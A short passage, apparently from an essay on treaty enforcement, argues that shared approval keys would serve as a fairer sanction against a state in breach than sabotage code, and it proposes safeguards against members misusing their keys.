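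Keys could do most of what a saboteur's code does, and they fit the definition of a sanction much better. The accused state agreed to the mechanism when it joined, nobody has to break into anything, and withholding approval is closer to outcasting than to destruction. A member could still misuse its key to hold back an innocent competitor, so the treaty would need to require a finding of breach before a member could withhold approval. But if the system records whose approval is missing, that member would find it very hard to deny having withheld it.
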